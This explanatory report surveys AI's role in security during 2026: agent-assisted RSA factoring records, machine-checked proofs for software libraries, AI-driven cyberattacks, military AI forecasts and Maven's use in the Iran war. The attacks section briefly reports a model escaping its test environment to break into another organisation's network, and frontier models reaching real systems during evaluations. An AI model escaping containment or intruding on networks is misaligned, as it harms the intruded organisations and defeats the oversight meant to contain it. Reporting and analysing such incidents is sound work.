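In September 2026 AI agents twice helped to break a code-breaking record. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor a certain large number into its two prime factors. Since 1991 people have tested its strength on a published list of challenge numbers. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's agent Devin. On September 19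 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

Two records in 16 days look like a sudden leap in AI's mathematical ability, but the agents did not find a new way to factor numbers. They adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the researchers then ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. The best known method for numbers of this kind, the number field sieve, takes an amount of work roughly proportional to

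e^(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to be factored. By this formula, 896 bits take about 7 times as much work as 829. In the same period, at the rate that Genewein and colleagues give for AI hardware, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 14-fold. Cheaper hardware could therefore account for the whole advance, and what had been missing was somebody with the skill and patience to rewrite the software. Agents now supply that labour cheaply.

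Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and Weis considers keys of that length vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. The US standards institute NIST told federal agencies to stop using them by the end of 2013, though some old devices still do. A key of 2,048 bits, the usual minimum today, takes roughly another billion times as much work. Adapting software will not close that gap. Only a much better method or a large quantum computer would threaten such keys, and the September records are not evidence of either.

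The other case benefits defenders. On October 22 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the project. A proof covers every input within its stated scope, whereas an ordinary test tries only some inputs and can miss the one that causes trouble. As with the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false.

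Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. The one for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. That figure is not directly comparable with the new work, because the seL4 proof shows that the program follows a complete description of what it should do, while the new proofs cover selected properties. Claude proved that test programs built from one library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error. The proof applies to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. It does not rule out other kinds of mistake, such as sending a password to the wrong person.

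Within its limits, a proof is more useful to a defender than a list of repaired flaws. Someone who has repaired ten flaws in a program doesn't know whether there is an eleventh that a better model may find next year. If a proof rules out a whole class of errors, even a better model can't find one in the code that the proof covers. Proofs could give software makers the lasting advantage that Anthropic hopes for, but 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, and somebody has to renew the proofs when the code changes.

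### Attacks, flaws and patches in 2026

Real attacks are the most direct evidence of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI had grown, most of it from AI companies' own analyses. Booz Allen lists several cases in which AI did more than assist attackers. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's network, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly using basic methods.

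These cases show that AI agents can break into real networks without step-by-step human direction. People usually hear only about the successes, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such break-ins happen or how often agents fail.

Defenders' work is better documented. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on November 3 that large software makers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The kernel figure may somewhat overstate the danger, because since 2024 the developers have given an official vulnerability number to almost any repaired bug that might affect security, and many of these are minor. The figure is still strong evidence that AI speeds up the discovery and repair of flaws, as Horne believes.

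However, users don't always install published patches, and old devices may never receive them. A complete comparison of attack and defence would measure how long attackers take to exploit each flaw and how long users take to install the patch. Nobody has published such figures for 2026.

Up to early November, the NCSC saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Then on November 24 the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, affecting organisations in several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), one of the programs involved was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The two statements from the NCSC are compatible, since AI-assisted attacks could have risen sharply from a low level without changing the total much, or attackers may have started using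 AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. The NCSC gave no numbers that would settle this.

It did say that the attackers gained speed, scale and lower costs. None of the weaknesses they used were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw. The AI programs were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might not be. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. So far the change is more modest than the one Booz Allen describes, and it mainly hurts organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

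But the attackers were not using the models that had done so well in the tests. The NCSC found that many relied on cheap models with downloadable weights, or on access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Attacks in the autumn of 2026 therefore partly reflect what the best models could do some months earlier. The AI Security Institute estimated that, for most of 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best commercial models in hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap in July 2026 at 4 to 7 months. It also reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights became public in November, matched a Claude model from June on three new ranges, although neither could finish the hardest range.

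The peaceful months after April are thus weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. The NCSC changed its tone after the Zero Energy results and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If downloadable models stay 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, but without its safeguards, will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027.

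## Claims about war and national security

Hacking is one of several ways in which AI could affect relations between states. A broader claim is that AI will soon give one state a military lead that its rivals cannot answer in time. The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes much more capable within a few years.
2. Armed forces and intelligence services adopt it.
3. It greatly increases what they can do.
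4. The balance of power shifts before rivals adjust.

If each of the four steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 41% likely (0.8⁴). The best-known versions of the claim are worded with much more certainty, but a 41% chance is still far too high for a defence ministry to ignore.

### Three versions of the claim

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote the best-known version, a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. It expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, as early as 2027. AGI would then speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence, which "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The chapter summaries on the website of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) add that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and that the US government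 will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. (Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he gains if investors share his view.)

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how this might happen. Its fictional defence officials wonder whether AI could be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the writers, suggests that this prospect may first get the US government's attention in early 2027. The writers have since stressed that 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

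Four OpenAI employees make a more cautious case in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). They interviewed senior figures in national security and avoid predicting dates. In their view, AI could change how well states can attack or deter each other, which resources they need to be powerful, and how long they can keep secrets. (OpenAI also supplies AI to the US military.)

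Their main example is the United States' planned fleet of twelve Columbia-class submarines, which deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030, then by 2040 the field would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. Before the last submarine was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service.

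The example depends on the assumption that AI will make research ten times as fast. By the example's figures, the last submarine will retire around 2080. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the science of 2040 would be what planners had expected for 2050, well within the submarine's planned life. AI would have to make research at least five times as fast for the science of 2080 to arrive by 2040. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how AI affects the pace of science.

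Weak baselines, lucky scores and leaked answers mainly affect the first step of the argument, because they can make AI seem to improve faster than it does. The third step is also open to doubt, since a system that does well on a test may do badly in the field. But errors in machine-learning papers have little bearing on how quickly armies buy software or how rivals respond, which may be the hardest steps to predict. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a commentator's review of the essay's dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

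### The billion-dollar programme of 1983

Several writers on security have recalled that AI had disappointed the Pentagon before. In 1983, after the early success of expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, $1 billion programme. *‘It’s Either a Panda or a Gibbon’* (Richbourg, 2018) quotes DARPA's hope of launching autonomous vehicles "capable of complex, far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions". According to *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), computer scientists called the plan unrealistic from the start, and the Pentagon came to regard it as a failure. Expert systems were hard to maintain and adapt to new subjects. By the late 1980s the government was cutting back new spending on the programme.

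Richbourg, a retired army officer, concluded that the military should expect less of AI. Ciocca and colleagues worried more about the reaction to failure. They feared that the military and other funders could abandon promising research for years, as they had after an earlier disappointment, and leave the United States behind its rivals.

Richbourg describes an earlier case that supports both conclusions. In the 1960s, after ten years of research and about $20 million of government money, a committee reported that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee was right about the systems of the time, and US funding stopped for at least a decade. But machine translation eventually worked very well, so anyone who took the report to mean that it never would was wrong.

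By late 2026 the Pentagon had not lost interest in AI again. Its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for just two pieces of battle-management software, while DARPA's whole ten-year programme of 1983 would cost roughly $3 billion in today's money. The Pentagon is also now paying for software that its staff already use every day, whereas much of what DARPA promised in 1983 did not yet exist.

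### Technical objections that have aged badly, and some that have not

The sceptics were most wrong about reasoning. In 2018 Richbourg thought that neural networks had little use beyond recognising patterns, and quoted a Google researcher who called the methods of the time "terrible at planning". Kannegieter (2024) wrote in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the website Lawfare, that language models can't reason, and cited two test results. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of sums right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best system scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

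Five months later, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC, using a very large amount of computing power. Since then, Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, and GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a simulated network in attacks that lasted many hours and required planning. Kannegieter also cited a survey in which researchers gave even odds that AI could automate work like their own by 2060. That date now looks much too late, given METR's estimate that AI is already responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. AGI may still not arrive by 2027, but the claim that AI cannot reason is no longer a good argument against that date.

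The objections about data are still partly valid. Richbourg called the defence industry a case of "tiny data", because militaries keep secret the data that a network would need. Language models have made this less of a problem, since they learn general skills from public text before any training on military material. Kannegieter expected public text to run short, perhaps by 2028, but developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. His other point, that experts have never written down much of what they know, still holds.

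Unreliability also remains a problem. Richbourg's title refers to a picture that a network correctly identified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for people to see, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Richbourg added that the network could not explain either answer to a commander. Newer models can write out reasons, but they still make confident mistakes. Pruet and colleagues include how well AI copes with deception in their list of open questions for 2026.

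In his 2022 National Interest article *What if Machine Learning Is Less Than It Seems?*, the political scientist Vincent Carchidi urged the Pentagon to support other approaches in case progress stalled. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. In a follow-up for the same magazine, *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*, he conceded that these concerns might look "decidedly unfounded", but argued that generative AI was only bringing machine learning to its limits sooner. No such limit has appeared in the three years since. He also doubted that enough consumers wanted AI in their search engines, but by early 2026 about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models.

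Another of Carchidi's worries, that a new version of a model may behave unpredictably, has become more important. In its AI strategy of January 9, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) ordered that its forces should have the newest models within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to find out how each model differs from the last.

Carchidi also expected the military's dependence on private companies to cause trouble if the technology stagnated and investors left. Instead, the trouble came from a contract dispute over a model that worked well. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026 the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of it because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal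 agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even by 2041, at approximately zero. Lindsay mainly argues that machines can collect information, make predictions and carry out attacks, but that judging what matters in a war is as human a task as it was in the Bronze Age, because computers don't care about anything.

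That argument uses "judgment" to mean both choosing a country's aims and choosing a good plan for a given aim. People may want to keep the political choice of aims for themselves, however capable AI becomes. Planning is a skill, and AI doesn't have to care about the result to be good at it. In METR's November tests, models were still weak at this kind of judgment but improving. Lindsay's essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will run a war alone, but little reason to rule out AGI by 2041.

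### Obstacles that remain even if progress is fast

Even a very capable AI is no use to an army that can't adopt it. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything. The Pentagon's faster route is meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology.

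Software can spread much faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot website for its staff, in December 2025. The Next Web reports that the site grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months (*The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By September it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). But these figures don't show how often people use the site or what they gain from it. Common uses include writing job descriptions and reports to Congress.

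Software for sensitive military networks takes longer to deploy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that choosing a supplier now takes days instead of months, but that the whole process, from inviting proposals to permission to run the software, can still take 18 months. *AI 2027* predicted that bureaucracy would slow the military's adoption of AI in late 2026, which was right about weapons but too pessimistic about office software.

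The scarcity of data from war is a separate obstacle. No two major powers have fought each other with current weapons, so an AI has no records from which to learn how such a war would go. The Pentagon's AI strategy includes a project to speed up simulations, which can generate any number of battles. But Kannegieter notes, about artificial data in general, that nobody can check whether it represents reality without real cases for comparison. An AI that does well in simulated wars may have learned mainly what the simulation's designers believed about war.

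An enemy will also try to deceive the AI. Pruet and colleagues discuss traps, moves that look good at first and turn out badly only several steps later. If the harm appears after eight steps, a planner has to look at least eight steps ahead to avoid the trap. Improving from seven steps to eight would therefore let it avoid the trap, but improving from three to four would not. A small lead in AI could therefore have a large and sudden military effect. This assumes that the planner knows the situation. If the enemy has given it false information about where enemy forces are, looking further ahead doesn't help.

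Finally, a lead over a rival helps only if it lasts longer than it takes to use. Suppose one country's models are six months ahead, but its army needs 18 months to field a new one, while a rival's needs only nine. The rival gets an equally good model six months later and fields it at month 15, three months before the leader. *AI 2027* put the leading Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026, and the AI Security Institute measured a similar lag in hacking ability for models that anyone can download. Rivals would find it harder to catch up if AI began to speed up AI research, or if only one or two countries could afford enough computing power.

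### AI in the war against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the largest test of military AI so far. The central AI tool was Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a project that began in 2017, so it took nine years to be used in a war on this scale.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains how the system works. Vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images. The program shows them on a map with data from other sensors and the positions of friendly forces. An officer selects a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. A language model, which was Claude when the war began, answers questions and looks for patterns in the data.

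US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. However, Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. If Cooper meant the number of targets, CSIS's tenfold figure greatly overstates the increase over what a well-prepared force could hit in a day without Maven.

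Choosing targets may still have become far more than twice as fast. An unnamed official cited by CSIS said computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and language models made it another five times as fast, for a combined factor of 50. But a strike also requires aircraft, crews and bombs, which software doesn't speed up nearly as much. If choosing targets used to take half of the time, making it 50 times as fast would make the whole process only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/50) = 1.96 times as fast. Nobody has published the real share, so this only shows how the two claims could both be true. Ammunition also became a constraint. According to Defense One, the Pentagon learned from the war that it needed a better way to plan operations around its stock of munitions.

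AI also saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller saving would be valuable. AI also helped protect aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, reports that AI cut the time to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Seck (2026), *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, quotes the head of Air Force special operations as saying the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", though outsiders can't check how many.

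The effect on the war's outcome is much less clear. Cooper says that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But O'Connor writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Three months before the war, Lindsay had listed "stumbling into long bloody wars that AI fails to win" among the real dangers of military AI.

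The United States used AI to speed up an important task but still did not achieve a decisive result against a much weaker opponent. That counts against the claim that faster operations lead to a new balance of power. It does not test Aschenbrenner's prediction, because Maven finds and ranks targets, whereas he predicted a superintelligence that invents new weapons or disables an enemy's defences.

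Speed also leaves less time to check targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many officers can check targets at once and can check some in advance. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it at more than 170. The school had once been part of a military base, and the US maps were out of date. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Other reports mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

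Whatever happened in Minab, a faster process with the same error rate makes more mistakes. If 1% of 13,000 targets are wrong, that is 130 mistakes. In 2023 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, said he needed "five nines" of correctness, or 99.999%. At that rate, even one wrong target among 13,000 would be unlikely. AI could in principle reduce errors by comparing old maps with new pictures, but militaries have to ask for this. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, though the increase may have had other causes.

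### Preparing too late and preparing in panic

People who expect rapid change reply that governments can't safely wait for proof. Pruet and colleagues describe how slowly states respond even with plenty of warning. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. About two decades passed before NIST opened a competition to find replacements, and organisations then needed more years to install them. That delay was acceptable only because quantum computers improved slowly. Pruet and colleagues fear that uncertainty about AI is creating a "false stability", in which governments put off costly changes because experts disagree about whether they will need them.

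The Pentagon's strategy document goes further and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI does what its makers intend. The document does not estimate either risk. Its advice makes most sense for tools whose mistakes people can catch and correct, such as office software, and is much harder to defend for a system that helps choose bombing targets.

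Kannegieter warns of the opposite mistake. Leaders who think a race will be over in three years can justify nearly anything to win it, such as nationalising AI companies or keeping out foreign researchers. With ten more years, they can invest in safety and build trust with rivals. Pruet and colleagues think the date matters less, because two years and ten are both short compared with the time security institutions need to change. Which of them is right depends on the decision. A navy buying submarines to last until about 2080 has to allow for powerful AI whether it arrives in 2028 or 2036, but the difference matters a great deal to a government considering emergency powers.

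It matters most for a government that is considering war. Suppose a country that is behind in AI believes that its rival has a probability p of gaining a decisive advantage. It expects to lose L if that happens, and expects that a war now would prevent it at a cost of W. In this simplified case, it has a motive to attack if

pL > W.

If a country's leaders think domination by a rival would be five times as bad as a war, a probability of domination above 20% is enough to give them a motive for war. Pruet and colleagues point out that this motive is weak if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because the country loses little by waiting, but strong if a small lead can suddenly become decisive.

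In this formula, p is what the leaders believe, so exaggerated claims about the speed of AI progress could make war more likely even if they are false. Playing down a real lead is also risky, since a rival that discovers it late may have even less time to respond calmly. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can produce, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency. These two numbers would make leaders' beliefs less of a guess.
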